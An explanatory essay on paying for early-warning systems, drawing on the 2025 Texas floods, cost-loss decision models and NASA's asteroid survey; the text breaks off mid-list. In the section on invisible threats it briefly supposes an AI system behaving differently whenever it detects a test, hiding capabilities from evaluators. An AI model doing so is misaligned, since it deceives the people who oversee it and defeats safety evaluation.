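# Paying for early warning and monitoring before a threat is visible

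## What does it mean to pay for warning before a threat is visible?

Kerr County, in the hills of central Texas, tried for most of a decade to find about $1 million for flood sensors on the Guadalupe River, without success. Early on 4 July 2025, the river rose while people slept. Floods in the region killed more than 130 people, 28 of them at one summer camp.

The county had failed to buy an early-warning system, which links sensors, analysis, communication and a prepared response so that people can act before harm arrives. Countries run such systems for storms, tsunamis, air attack, epidemics and asteroids, and governments and AI companies have started to build rough equivalents for dangerous AI capabilities. Buyers of any such system have to spend most of the money while nothing seems wrong, and in most years they see no benefit from it. They have to spend early because a gauge must be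 in the river before the rain falls, an analyst takes years to train, and the people downstream need to have agreed (and preferably practised) what they will do when the siren goes.

A warning project in Kerr County, Texas, went unfunded after a series of refusals that each seemed reasonable at the time. According to WABE's *A decade of missed opportunities*, the project would have cost about 1.5% of the county's annual budget. The state turned down a first application in 2016, partly because the county had no current hazard mitigation plan on file. The next year, Hurricane Harvey flooded Houston and the grants went to counties in the disaster area, while the council of Kerrville, Kerr County's largest city, voted 4–0 against contributing $50,000. In 2024 the state offered a $50,000 grant and an interest-free loan of $950,000, but the local river authority considered the terms too poor to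 accept.

The $1 million might also not have saved the people who died. Some residents had objected to the cost of sirens and the noise they expected from repeated alarms, so the county commissioners chose a plan with only sensors, which left local officials to alert people. Satija and Grunau reported in *Kerr County has new flood sirens* (2026) that the three county officials who should have been in charge that night were all out of town or asleep when the water started to rise. Nearby Comfort, a town of 2,000, did have a siren. It sounded a flat three-minute tone, and people left the way they had practised.

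### The four parts of a warning system

The usual list of an early warning system's parts comes from the UN. *Early warning system*, the definition published by the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), has four elements, which the UN's Early Warnings for All initiative has turned into four pillars. UN Secretary-General António Guterres launched the initiative in March 2022, aiming to cover everyone on Earth by 2027. UNDRR's *Early Warnings for All* names a lead agency for each pillar. The 2025 flood in Kerr County illustrates fairly well what each pillar is for.

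1. Risk knowledge, led by UNDRR itself, means knowing which hazards threaten which people. The county was not short of it. The area's nickname was Flash Flood Alley, and a flood in 1987 had killed eight people on a church camp bus.
2. Detection and forecasting, led by the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), means seeing the hazard come. The National Weather Service did send out serious flash flood warnings that morning. But the river authority's old gauge system had fallen into disrepair, and with no working gauge anywhere near the camp, nobody could see how fast the water was rising.
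3. Communication, led by the International Telecommunication Union, means getting the warning to the people in the way. According to Grist's *What another Texas flood revealed about the state's warning system*, dispatchers held back some local alerts while they waited for a supervisor's approval, and the county never activated a federal system that can reach nearly every mobile phone in the area.
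4. Response capability, led by the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies, means that people can do something useful once they know. The county's emergency coordinator was out sick, and the county had appointed no backup.

The parts work in series, so the weakest one limits the whole. Even a perfect forecast is useless if it reaches nobody. As an invented example, if each of the four parts works 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain works about 66% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If communication then drops to 20%, the chain falls to about 15%. Making the other three parts perfect would raise that only to 20%, while fixing communication alone would bring it back to 66%. The next dollar is therefore usually best spent on the weakest part, unless that part is extremely expensive to repair.

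(The multiplication is a bit too strict, because people improvise. When the Guadalupe flooded again in July 2026, no siren sounded in Paul Welch's part of the county, and he had gone to bed after checking the river gauges at midnight. A neighbour phoned him at four in the morning and he got out.)

The weakest part of a warning system varies a lot. In December 2004 the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center in Hawaii quickly detected the Sumatra earthquake, but its staff could not tell whether a tsunami had formed, as PBS reported. The centre had trained analysts and some sensors, but no one to call in India, Sri Lanka or the Maldives. Those countries were outside the Pacific system, and the director of the US National Weather Service said in the Los Angeles Times' *Across the Globe, a Warning Sounded* that his service had no contacts for them in its address book. The staff did get word to East Africa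 through the State Department, hours before the waves arrived. The tsunami killed about 228,000 people, according to Senesac and Romano's *The Indian Ocean Tsunami of 2004*.

With wars, the problem more often lies in the response. *Warning Without Response*, by Monnier, Benett and colleagues, describes a "warning-response gap", in which the data may point to a conflict about to break out where nobody has the operational capacity to respond quickly, and decision-makers busy with existing crises ask for more certainty before they act.

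The UN's planners seem to accept the point about weak parts. In WMO's *Early Warnings for All*, the action plan for 2023 to 2027, they ask for $3.1 billion of new investment across four pillars, with less than 40% going to any one pillar. But counting systems is easier than finding their weak parts. According to WMO's *Global Status of Multi-Hazard Early Warning Systems 2025*, 119 countries, or 60%, now report having a multi-hazard system. UNDRR says that fewer than half of the countries with existing warning systems have adequate information about their own risks, which every other part of a system depends on.

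After 2025, Texas paid for flood warning, with a heavy emphasis on sirens. By the start of July 2026, six sirens stood on 50-foot poles in western Kerr County, but the emergency coordinator still called the rules for when to sound them a "work in progress". Tom Moser, the former county commissioner who led the project team, told Satija and Grunau that this was the wrong order. Two weeks later the flood came, and three people died, compared with 139 the year before by Grist's count.

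Most of that probably didn't come from the sirens. John Nielsen-Gammon, the state climatologist, thinks the slower rain may have mattered most. It fell at 2 to 5 inches an hour rather than 4 to 6, so the water took longer to build up. The storm was also larger and easier to track, forecasters began briefing officials four days before the river peaked, and residents who remembered the previous July checked on their neighbours and heeded the calls to leave. Because so many things changed at once, we can't estimate the sirens' value from a single before-and-after comparison.

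### Lead time, response time and the ways a warning can go wrong

A smoke alarm is the smallest early-warning system most people own, and it is enough to define the rest of the vocabulary.

Lead time is the time between a usable warning and the harm it warns of. Response time is the time needed to decide on and carry out protective action. A warning helps fully only if the lead time is at least as long as the response time. Suppose a smoke alarm gives 120 seconds of lead time before thick smoke fills the hallway. A family that needs 90 seconds to wake up, collect the children and reach the door gets out, but an elderly couple who need 140 seconds do not, even though the alarm worked.

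Fire engineers make this comparison between "available" and "required" safe egress time. Cleary (2014), in *Improving Smoke Alarm Performance*, used it to estimate how little smoke should set off an alarm. He started with US fire statistics for 2007 to 2011. In fatal home fires where an alarm operated, a third of the victims were trying to escape or rescue someone else when they were fatally injured, so the warning had not left them enough time.

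The word "usable" matters in that definition because people can't act on a warning until they notice it. The *Warning Value Chain Glossary*, written for people who work on weather and flood warnings, measures lead time from when somebody issues the warning, which overstates the usable time if the public is asleep. During the 2026 floods, a woman in Batesville, Texas, had her phone on do-not-disturb, and a friend had to call five or six times before she woke, according to ABC News' *Texas Hill Country floods test new warning systems* (2026).

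A hit is a warning that harm follows. A false alarm is a warning that no harm follows, and a miss is harm that arrives without a warning. If the alarm sounds and the house is on fire, that's a hit; if it sounds because of the toast, that's a false alarm; if the house burns and the battery is dead, that's a miss. (There is also the ordinary night with no fire and no alarm, which is what the owner gets nearly every time, and which feels exactly like owning no alarm at all.)

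A warning should count as correct if harm would have come had nobody acted. Suppose a smoke alarm sounds, somebody takes a smoking pan off the stove, and nothing burns. This would be a false alarm under a literal reading of the definition, because no harm followed. The distinction hardly matters with floods, since the river rises whatever people do, but it matters a great deal with epidemics, because a good enough response prevents the event that would have proved the warning right.

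False alarms and misses also trade off against each other. A more sensitive smoke alarm warns of a fire earlier, but cooking also sets it off more often. These false alarms can lead to later misses, because people respond by removing the battery. UL's *Smoke Alarm Messages for Fire Safety Professionals* (2024) cites cooking alarms as the leading reason for disabling a smoke alarm, and adds that batteries were missing or disconnected in 46% of the home fires where an alarm was present but did not operate.

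People who run warning systems disagree about whether to risk warning too often or too seldom. The Pacific Tsunami Warning Center held that warning too often was far better, Senesac and Romano write, while officials in Kerr County said after the 2025 flood that they had been reluctant to "cry wolf" by ordering evacuations. The choice should depend on the consequences of each kind of error, though in practice it often seems to depend on temperament.

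Smoke alarms work well despite their faults. Working alarms cut the risk of dying in a home fire by 60%, according to a National Fire Protection Association figure in Firehouse's *Latest U.S. Smoke Alarm Data Reinforces Critical Importance of Fire Prevention Week* (2024). Some of that gap may come from differences between households, since people who test their alarms are presumably careful in other ways too.

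### Four ways a threat can be invisible

Sensors detect things that tend to accompany danger rather than danger itself, so the choice of what to measure determines which dangers they detect late. Cleary describes this even among smoke alarms, where the ionization type responds late to smouldering fires and the photoelectric type responds somewhat late to flaming ones. Smoke is an easy case, and "not yet visible" covers at least four quite different situations.

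Asteroid impacts are a known hazard, even though the next asteroid to hit Earth has not been seen. Any asteroid on course for Earth already exists and follows an orbit that astronomers can calculate. Telescopes can look for it as a faint dot moving against the stars, and enough sightings let astronomers predict the date of impact, perhaps decades ahead. The search can also be nearly completed, because each large object that astronomers find and rule out slightly reduces the remaining risk. River floods are a known hazard too, but monitoring them with gauges has to continue indefinitely.

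A novel virus is a new member of a known class. Doctors know roughly what respiratory viruses do, but a test built for the last one may not detect the new one. Laboratories can instead look for signs typical of the class, such as a cluster of pneumonia cases in which standard tests can't identify the cause, or an unfamiliar genetic sequence in sewage that grows more common every week. Both signs appear only after the virus has infected some people, so the lead time benefits those who haven't yet been infected.

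Unlike a fire, an attacker can study a warning system and try to evade it. Pilots fly low to avoid radar, and intruders in a computer network pick the route that the defenders watch least. Sensors should therefore look for things that are hard to conceal, such as the radar echo from an aircraft's body, or the fuel and field hospitals that an army has to move before it can attack. A lack of warning signs is poor evidence of safety, because a competent attacker hides them on purpose. The historical record is also unreliable, because a good sensor in one place changes where the next attack comes from.

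A future AI capability is stranger still, because the danger does not yet exist when somebody has to decide whether to fund monitoring. There is no object to photograph and no first patient. Monitors can only look for precursors: the computing power and money going into training, the trend in scores from one model to the next, and the results of capability evaluations, which are tests of what an AI system can do, especially in dangerous fields such as cyberattack or biology. Somebody has to guess in advance which lesser skills come before the dangerous one and build tests for them. If the guess is wrong, the tests measure the wrong skills. A low score is also ambiguous, since the system may lack the skill or the testers may have failed to draw it out. And a trend is a good guide only until a capability jump, which is a rise in what AI systems can do that is larger or earlier than the preceding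 trend implied.

These categories overlap. A virus that somebody engineers and releases on purpose is both new and hidden. If an AI system behaved differently whenever it detected a test, people evaluating its capabilities would face the same problem of concealment that an adversary poses.

### Two models of being ready

Spotting a threat is of little use unless some capacity to respond exists or can be built in time. Planners can arrange this in two broad ways. In the incremental model, they build and maintain capacity step by step, whether or not a threat is in sight. In the mobilisation model, they keep a small base and plans, and expand fast once they accept a warning. Both terms come from defence planning, where the capacity is troops and factories, but they apply to preparedness in general, including hospital beds, vaccine plants, river gauges and teams that test AI systems.

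The choice affects how much warning a country needs, because under the mobilisation model the time it takes to expand is part of the response time. Moser thinks that Kerr County could set up a full flood-warning system in probably less than six months, which is quick for public works. In 2025 forecasters began briefing local officials less than 24 hours before the disaster. A county that started building its system only after that briefing could have finished nearly six months too late.

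## How is the value of a warning calculated?

A warning is worth whatever people gain by acting differently because of it. Decision theorists call this gain the value of information, and they define it as the expected gain from choosing with the information rather than without it. A county that would evacuate anyway, or would stay put whatever the forecast, gains nothing from even a perfect forecast.

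*Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (Raiffa and Schlaifer, 1961) sets out the standard way to calculate this value. It covers experiments, meaning roughly any way of getting evidence before a choice, such as a river gauge. The buyer has to value the experiment before running it, so they work out the best action for each possible result. They then average the payoffs of those actions, weighting each by the probability of its result, and compare the average with the payoff of the best action available without the experiment.

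Suppose a hypothetical riverside campsite floods in 2% of years. A flood destroys trailers worth $600,000 unless the owner has already hauled them uphill, which costs $50,000 in labour and refunds. Without a gauge to warn of floods, the owner never hauls them, because the average flood loss is $12,000 a year (2% of $600,000), less than the $50,000 it would cost to haul them every year.

Now suppose a gauge upstream gives an alarm in 80% of flood years and in 5% of years without a flood. It gives a correct alarm in 1.6% of all years and a false one in 4.9%, for a total of 6.5%. The chance of a flood after an alarm is therefore about 25%. Leaving the trailers in place would then cost about $148,000 on average, while hauling them costs $50,000, so the owner hauls them and saves about $98,000 on average. When the gauge gives no alarm, the chance of a flood drops to 0.4%, but this adds no value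 because the owner would have left the trailers in place anyway. Since the saving occurs in only 6.5% of years, the gauge is worth $6,350 a year.

Three out of four of these alarms are false, and the owner should still obey every one.

The same method gives an upper limit on what a warning is worth. Ronald Howard, in a 1966 paper on the value of information, asked what a decision-maker should pay a clairvoyant. With a gauge that predicted every flood perfectly, the owner would haul only in flood years. The average cost would fall from 12 a year to 1, so the gauge would be worth 11 a year. No real gauge can be worth more than that to this owner. If even a perfect gauge isn't worth its price, nobody needs to estimate how good the real one would be.

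### The cost-loss model

Meteorologists use a simple version of this calculation called the cost-loss model. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces it to a 1922 paper by Ångström. Carter's *Weather Forecasts, Users' Economic Expenses and Decision Strategies* (1972) credits Thompson and Brier (1955) with showing that, over many decisions, users do best if they protect whenever the probability of bad weather exceeds the cost of protection divided by the loss. Allan Murphy developed the model further in the 1960s and 1970s.

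The model needs five quantities:

- p is the chance of the hazard in a given year.
- h is the hit rate, or the share of hazard years in which the alarm sounds.
- f is the false-alarm rate, or the share of hazard-free years in which the alarm sounds.
- A is the loss that protection averts.
- C is the cost of protecting.

Suppose first that protecting every year wouldn't pay, which means that p·A is less than C. Somebody without a warning system then never protects, and loses p·A in an average year. Somebody who acts on every alarm has three kinds of expense. Hits cost p·h·C, because protection has to be paid for even when the alarm is right. Misses cost p·(1 − h)·A. False alarms cost (1 − p)·f·C. Subtracting all three from p·A leaves the yearly value of acting on alarms:

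V = p·h·(A − C) − (1 − p)·f·C

The first term is the expected saving from hits, and the second is the expected loss from false alarms. For the campsite, p = 0.02, h = 0.8, f = 0.05, A = 600 and C = 50, so V = 8.8 − 2.45 = 6.35, which matches the longer calculation.

If protection is cheap enough, a warning should be compared with protecting all the time, as people do with seat belts. If hauling the trailers cost only 2, the owner should haul them every year and ignore the gauge, because relying on it would save less than 2 a year in hauling but lose the trailers in one flood out of five. If hauling cost nearly as much as the trailers, the owner should ignore the gauge and leave them where they are. Richardson shows that a warning provides the largest share of its possible value between these extremes, where C equals p·A and always protecting and never protecting cost the same on average.

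The same forecast can be valuable to one person and useless to a neighbour. Richardson studied the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' yes-or-no forecasts of rain five days ahead for the winter of 2001–02. Users whose ratio of protection cost to potential loss was around 0.3 got up to 40% of the value of perfect forecasts, while those with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6 got none. He proposes publishing the probability of rain so that each user can choose when to act. In the few studies he cites, the ratio is usually low: 0.02 to 0.05 for fruit growers and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. A public siren can't be adjusted for each user, because everyone in earshot hears it at the same threshold.

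The campsite figures also show how easily the value disappears.

| Case | f | A | Yearly value of acting on alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original gauge | 0.05 | 600 | 6.35 |
| More false alarms | 0.2 | 600 | −1 |
| Shorter lead time | 0.05 | 300 | 1.55 |

With a false-alarm rate of 0.2, an alarm raises the chance of a flood only to 7.5%. The owner should haul only if the chance is above 8.3% (50 divided by 600), so the owner should ignore the alarm, which makes the system worth zero. It would be worth −1 only to an owner who had to act on every alarm, perhaps because of a local law or an insurance contract.

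In the third case, the gauge is so close to the campsite that the owner has time to save only half of the trailers, at the same cost. Halving the loss averted cuts the value of the warning by about three quarters, because the owner still pays in full for every haul, including those after false alarms. Extra lead time can therefore be worth much more than it seems, as long as people can use it to save something.

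Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, examined what happens as the hazard gets rarer. For warnings to beat never acting, the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate, h/f, has to exceed (C/(A − C)) × ((1 − p)/p). For the campsite this threshold is about 4.5, so the good gauge exceeds it with a ratio of 16, while the bad one falls short at 4. If the flood came once in a thousand years and nothing else changed, the threshold would be about 91, and a gauge with an 80% hit rate could give no more than one false alarm in about 110 years.

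A rarer flood may also be a bigger one. If the averted loss grows as fast as the probability shrinks, the threshold hardly moves. Stephenson points out that losses have an upper bound, so they can't keep growing indefinitely as events become rarer. Hit rates also tend to fall towards zero for the most extreme events. He concludes that for vanishingly rare events, a system lowers average losses only if it issues warnings much less often than the events occur. This makes it hard to justify a sensitive alarm for a very rare disaster on average losses alone.

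It's also hard to tell which kind of gauge one has bought. Palmer and Richardson, in *Decisions, decisions…!*, suggest that users could check after a season whether the forecasts had helped them. That works for rain, but floods are too rare. In 20 years without a flood, the good gauge would give about one false alarm on average and the worthless gauge about four, and either could easily give two. The hit rate is even harder to check, because the owner would wait 50 years on average for a single flood.

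The basic model treats each year as separate and assumes that people obey the last alarm as readily as the first. *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* drops both assumptions, adding penalties for losses that compound and for the trust that users lose after repeated false alarms. In that framework, a forecast's value is highly sensitive to the assumptions about compounding. If half of a town stops responding to warnings, even the basic model gives half the value, although the sensors work as well as before.

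### When nobody agrees on the probability

So far the owner has known that p is 2%. For most hazards worth worrying about, people either don't know p or disagree about it, sometimes by a factor of a hundred or more.

Raiffa and Schlaifer would say p still exists, because they treated a probability as the weight a decision-maker puts on a possible state of the world. They thought writing these weights down made decisions less arbitrary. But a county has five commissioners, and each may well choose a different weight.

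Break-even analysis gets around some of these disputes by working backwards. Suppose the gauge costs 3 a year to own and maintain. It pays for itself if V is at least 3, which for the original gauge means:

p·0.8·550 − (1 − p)·0.05·50 = 3

The solution is p = 0.0124, or about 1.2%, which is one flood in 80 years. A commissioner who expects a flood every 30 years and one who expects a flood every 70 years should both buy the gauge. One who expects a flood every 200 years should not buy it, and should ignore its alarms even if it were free. The commissioners therefore need to agree only on whether p is above or below 1.2%, which is much easier than agreeing on its exact value.

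The break-even probability of a flood depends on the quality of the system. It rises to 2.9% with the higher false-alarm rate and to 2.7% with the shorter lead time, so neither gauge is worth 3 a year at the original 2%. A county that debates the probability of a flood at length but accepts the supplier's false-alarm rate without checking it is therefore probably focusing on the wrong number.

When the plausible range for p straddles the break-even point, the calculation can't settle the matter. A robust choice is one that does tolerably well across the whole range, even if it isn't the best at any single estimate. Here are the owner's average yearly expenses under three policies, for chances of a flood from 0.2% to 10%:

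| Yearly chance of a flood | Do nothing | Buy the gauge and obey it | Haul every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.2 | 5.8 | 50 |
| 2% | 12 | 8.7 | 50 |
| 10% | 60 | 21.3 | 50 |

One common rule is to minimise the largest regret, which is the gap between what a policy costs and what the best policy would have cost. An owner who does nothing could have a regret of about 39 if the chance turns out to be 10%, and one who hauls every year could have a regret of about 49 if it turns out to be 0.2%. With the gauge, the largest regret is under 5. The owner pays for hauling only after an alarm, so being wrong about the chance costs little more than the gauge and a few wasted hauls.

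A weakness of this rule is that the answer depends only on the ends of the range. If one commissioner insists that the yearly chance of a flood could be above 60%, the answer changes to hauling every year, no matter how few people believe the figure. The table also assumes that h and f are known. For a hazard nobody has seen yet, they may be as disputed as p, and then the range has to cover them too.

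Some economists keep a central estimate and show how the result changes with the assumptions. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) does this for dangers that could cause human extinction. It puts the total natural risk at roughly one in a billion per year, with a range from ten times lower to ten times higher, and varies the discount rate, population growth and other assumptions. The benefit of halving man-made risks over the next century remains substantial across the range the paper considers plausible, though its dollar value falls as the discount rate rises.

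### Keeping options open

The campsite owner faces much the same choice every year, and a wasted haul affects only that year, but other choices are permanent. Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied permanent choices in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. Their standard case is wild land that somebody could develop now or later but never restore.

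Suppose a town can drain a wetland and gain farmland worth 100. In ten years, hydrologists will know whether the wetland holds back floods. It's equally likely to be worth 180 as flood protection or nothing, so keeping it is worth 90 on average. A town that compares 100 with 90 drains the wetland.

But the town can also wait ten years, which costs it 10 in lost farm income. It then keeps the wetland if the wetland turned out to be worth 180, and otherwise drains it for 90. The average of those is 135, which is more than the 100 from draining now. The prospect of learning has raised the value of not draining now from 90 to 135. The difference of 45 is the quasi-option value, which the OECD describes as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

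This is close to the value of information, but the two can differ. Without the hydrologists, the town would have drained the wetland and gained 100, so their work improves its prospects by 35, not 45. Hanemann (1989) showed in *Information and the concept of option value* that the two quantities are distinct, although one bounds the other.

Environmentalists understandably like this argument. However, two complications make it hard to justify defending against every danger now just because its harm can't be undone.

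The value of waiting depends on where the information comes from. Hanemann (1985) pointed out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher had assumed "independent learning", in which information arrives over time whether or not anyone develops the land, as when hydrologists will report in ten years either way. With floods and epidemics, a good part of the information arrives only if somebody has paid for gauges and laboratories. A town that postpones its decision without monitoring anything gives up the benefits of acting sooner and learns little in return. The value of waiting is therefore largely a reason to pay for monitoring.

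Protection can also be irreversible, which further complicates the calculation. The OECD notes that investment and policy costs may be irreversible, as well as benefits, and gives the example of fishing fleets, whose boats are hard to convert to other uses. A flood wall is similarly hard to convert. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) examines the link between quasi-option value and Dixit and Pindyck's theory of business investment, in which uncertainty and irreversibility also create an option value. A company that delays building a factory until it knows more about demand uses the same argument as a conservationist, though for the opposite purpose.

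Suppose a town thinks there is a 25% chance that its river has become dangerous, in which case a flood will cause $600 million of damage. A wall would prevent all of the damage, but it costs $100 million and has no resale value. Building it now has an expected benefit of $150 million, for a net gain of $50 million, so it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test.

Suppose the town could instead spend $5 million on monitoring that reliably shows whether the river is dangerous, and build the wall only if it is. The flood might arrive before the wall is finished. If that happens in a fifth of the dangerous cases, waiting has a net gain of $95 million (0.25 × 0.8 × 500 − 5), nearly twice as much as building now. Waiting gains more because the town saves $100 million in the three cases out of four where it doesn't need a wall.

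Waiting stays ahead until the flood beats the wall more than about 56% of the time. Past that point the town should build at once, since the warning would usually come too late to use. Before it relies on monitoring, the town needs an honest estimate of how long a wall takes to build. (If nobody knows when the flood might come, that comparison is much harder to make.)

Quasi-option value is a stronger argument for cheap monitoring than for early large-scale defence. Monitoring costs little to abandon if the danger turns out to be imaginary, and it produces the information that makes waiting worthwhile. Building an expensive wall early removes the option of deciding against it once more is known.

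### Does a large enough loss justify any spending?

People who want more spending on protection against catastrophes sometimes skip this calculation. They use a strong form of the precautionary argument, which holds that if the possible loss is large enough, even a tiny probability justifies any cost of protection, and debating p is a distraction.

This is partly correct, because V rises with A, so a larger averted loss makes a higher false-alarm rate tolerable. The bad gauge at the campsite, with f = 0.2, becomes worth acting on once A passes about 660. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* cites Toby Ord's argument that even very small yearly risks to humanity's survival justify large spending today if we count the effects on all future generations. The paper's baseline also counts those generations equally, with no discounting, which makes the loss enormous.

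But A is only the loss that protection averts, which may be a small part of the total loss or none of it. If no action can reduce the loss, a warning has no value. Suppose the campsite's gauge detected a disaster that would destroy the whole region, and hauling trailers uphill did nothing to help. A would be zero. Obeying the alarms would cost 3.25 a year in hauling, and ignoring them would cost nothing extra, so the gauge would be worth zero whether the disaster destroyed $600,000 of property or $600 billion.

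(One could object that people might want to know anyway, to say goodbye to each other. That's fair, and a decision theorist would count it as a way of acting on the warning. It's unlikely to be what the budget committee had in mind.)

A better objection is that "no one can act on it" often means that no one can act on it yet. A warning decades ahead gives engineers time to invent a defence, as planners of asteroid surveys assume. The warning's value then depends on the chance that the defence works and is ready in time, which the buyer has to estimate. The 2025 paper calculates the benefit of halving man-made catastrophic risk, but not how much of that reduction a given warning system could deliver.

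The strong argument also doesn't help a government divide its budget. A government that accepts it for pandemics has to accept it for supervolcanoes and anything else that might kill everyone, and it can't spend without limit on all of them. To decide between them, it needs to know roughly how much harm each dollar would avert, which again requires estimating p, h and A.

Advocates may not need the strong version. According to the same paper's survey, Kemp and colleagues consider expected-value analysis insufficient for climate catastrophes, while Shulman and Thornley accept standard cost-benefit analysis and still conclude that governments should spend much more on catastrophic risks.

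A weaker form of precaution is mathematically sound. The formula for V uses averages, but someone who could be ruined by one bad year or month should care about more than the average. Stephenson worked through an example with a month of daily forecasts, where a damaging freeze comes on one day in 30 and protection costs a tenth of the loss. To minimise average losses, the user should choose a warning threshold that gives a false-alarm rate of 0.08. To minimise losses in an unusually bad month, the best rate is 0.23. The higher rate means nearly seven false alarms a month instead of two or three, but the system catches about three quarters of the freezes instead of just under half. The gap between the two rates widens as events get rarer, so the discouraging result about rare disasters applies mainly to people who could withstand an unusually bad period.

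Carter measured the cost of this sort of caution using five-hour forecasts of cloud height at Seattle from September 1965 to March 1966. He used a table of aviation costs to compare several rules for acting on the forecasts. The rule that minimised long-run expense cost 10.3% of the losses that could be protected against. A more cautious rule, meant for an operator with too little capital to survive a run of bad luck, cost 11.2%. Acting as if the weather would turn out one category worse than forecast cost 13.2%.

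## How was the search for unseen asteroids justified?

In 1998 NASA adopted the goal of finding 90% of near-Earth objects more than 1 km across within ten years. Near-Earth objects are asteroids, and a few comets, whose orbits bring them near Earth. Astronomers knew of none on course to hit Earth, and by later estimates one more than 1 km across hits only about once every half a million years.

The idea dated from a 1992 report to NASA, which recommended a Spaceguard Survey, named after one in an Arthur C. Clarke novel, to reach the same 90% in 25 years. In 1994 pieces of a comet hit Jupiter and left dark marks that amateurs could see through small telescopes. A second report to NASA, in 1995, proposed reaching 90% in 15 years.

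The case for Spaceguard was based on the average number of deaths per year from large asteroid impacts. In 1992 astronomers thought that an asteroid had to be about 1.5 to 2 km wide to damage the climate of the whole planet. They expected such an impact about once in a million years, with a billion or more deaths. That is an average of a thousand deaths a year, although nearly every year has none. Spaceguard's goal was to find asteroids at least 1 km wide, which left some margin for error.

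By 2002 the survey was going well, so NASA appointed a team of a dozen specialists, chaired by Grant Stokes of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to work out whether finding smaller asteroids was worth the money. Congress later based its instructions on the team's report, NASA's *Study to Determine the Feasibility of Extending the Search for Near-Earth Objects* (2003).

### Pricing the search step by step

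The team divided asteroids into size classes and did the same sum for each. For asteroids between 141 and 177 metres across, it goes like this:

1. Count them. Astronomers can estimate how many asteroids they have missed by checking how often a telescope comes across one that is already in the catalogue. If nine out of ten are old acquaintances, the catalogue is about 90% complete. The team drew on several kinds of estimate to get a formula for the number of potentially hazardous objects, meaning those whose orbits come within 7.5 million km of Earth's: N = 198 × D^−2.354, where D is a diameter in kilometres and N is the number of objects larger than that. Halving the diameter multiplies the number by about five. The formula gives roughly 20,000 objects larger than 140 metres, of which about 8,400 are in this class.
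2. Work out how often they hit. A single hazardous object hits Earth about once in 120 million years on average, so one of the 8,400 hits about once in 14,000 years.
3. Estimate the deaths. A rocky asteroid of this size would devastate everything within about 40 km. That is roughly ten millionths of the Earth's surface, so with 6 billion people spread evenly over the globe it would kill about 58,000.
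4. Multiply. A death toll of 58,000 once in 14,000 years comes to about four deaths a year.

People are spread unevenly over the globe. When the team simulated impacts over a population map, only about a quarter killed anyone, because the rest hit the sea or empty land. The average death toll stays the same, but it combines many harmless impacts with a few terrible ones.

The team then added up three kinds of damage across all the size classes. They also estimated how much of the danger would come from asteroids that nobody had found by 2008, when the first survey was due to end.

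| Kind of damage | Casualties a year, before any survey | Casualties a year from objects still unfound in 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Blast on land | 61 | 51 |
| Tsunami | 182 | 156 |
| Global climate | 1,011 | 88 |
| Total | 1,254 | 295 |

The team expected the first survey to deal with about three quarters of the danger, nearly all of it from large asteroids. It would find few of the smaller ones, leaving about 98% of those in the 141 to 177 metre class uncatalogued.

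These figures are much less certain than they look. The team estimated the remaining total at 81 to 1,105 casualties a year. For the global effects, they had to assume what share of humanity would die, from 10% for an asteroid of about 1.6 km to 90% for one of 10 km. The tsunami "casualties" were people living in the flooded zone. The team expected most of them to escape and perhaps a tenth to die, and used the number as a stand-in for property damage.

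The target chosen was to find 90% of the hazardous objects larger than 140 metres. This would deal with 90% of the remaining danger from asteroids under 1 km and would also find nearly all the larger ones still undiscovered. Total expected casualties would fall from about 300 a year to fewer than 30. There was little point in searching for objects smaller than about 50 metres, because most rocky asteroids of that size break up too high to do much harm.

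To compare this with the cost, NASA's team valued a life at $1.6 million, a world average scaled down from American figures, and added $98,000 a person for infrastructure. At those values, preventing 300 casualties a year is worth about $500 million a year. That figure is probably too high, because many of the people counted as casualties would have escaped a tsunami. The systems that could reach the target cost between $236 million and $397 million in total, over 7 to 20 years. Almost every system the team examined paid for itself within its first year of operation, though in a few cases that used the lowest estimate of the danger, it took a year or two longer.

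The team's fastest option would cost less than its most expensive one. The most expensive system, at $397 million, combined a half-metre space telescope in an orbit like that of Venus with a 4-metre telescope on the ground. The fastest was a larger space telescope in the same kind of orbit, working alone, which would take less than ten years and cost $328 million to $374 million. Three 4-metre telescopes on the ground would cost about $234 million and finish the survey in 15 years.

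A high ratio of benefit to cost can also be misleading. LINEAR, the survey telescope that was already finding most of the asteroids, had the best ratio in the main comparison. Running it for another ten years would cost $12.5 million and return 181 times that, while the three new telescopes would return only 19 times their cost. A better test is to compare the extra benefit with the extra cost. By the team's estimates, the new telescopes would cost $221 million more than LINEAR and provide about $2.3 billion more in benefits over the first ten years, or roughly ten dollars for each extra dollar spent.

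### What finding an asteroid changes

Searching for asteroids does not change the chance that one hits Earth next century, so the 2003 team's claim that a survey "eliminates" risk is a little odd.

A survey shows which objects are dangerous. Until it is done, nobody can tell, so all 20,000 count as a threat. Once astronomers have found an object, they can calculate where it will be for about the next hundred years, and nearly all turn out to be harmless. On the 2003 figures, the chance that any object larger than 140 metres hits Earth in a given century is about 1.7%, so a complete survey would most likely, by far, find none on course to hit Earth in that time.

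Most of the value lies in the other 1.7%, where somebody would act differently because of what the search found. For this reason, the team separated "cataloguing" from "warning". Cataloguing finds an asteroid years or decades ahead, in time to deflect it, so the team credited it with saving both lives and property. Warning finds an asteroid days to months ahead, when people can only evacuate, so the team credited it only with saving lives.

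That credit assumes that somebody can deflect an asteroid, and in 2003 nobody had tried. Paying for the survey therefore meant paying for the chance to use a defence that didn't exist yet. The team conceded that its benefit figures might be an upper limit, since they depended on how much damage people could avoid with advance notice. It also left the price of a deflection mission out of the costs. This omission probably doesn't invalidate the argument, because a government would need the mission only in the unlikely case that the survey found a threatening asteroid.

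How much lead time a defence needs depends on the method. The National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) sorted the methods roughly as follows:

- With less than a year or two of warning, evacuation and other civil defence may be the only choice.
- Slowly pushing or pulling an asteroid takes decades, and works only on objects up to about 100 metres across.
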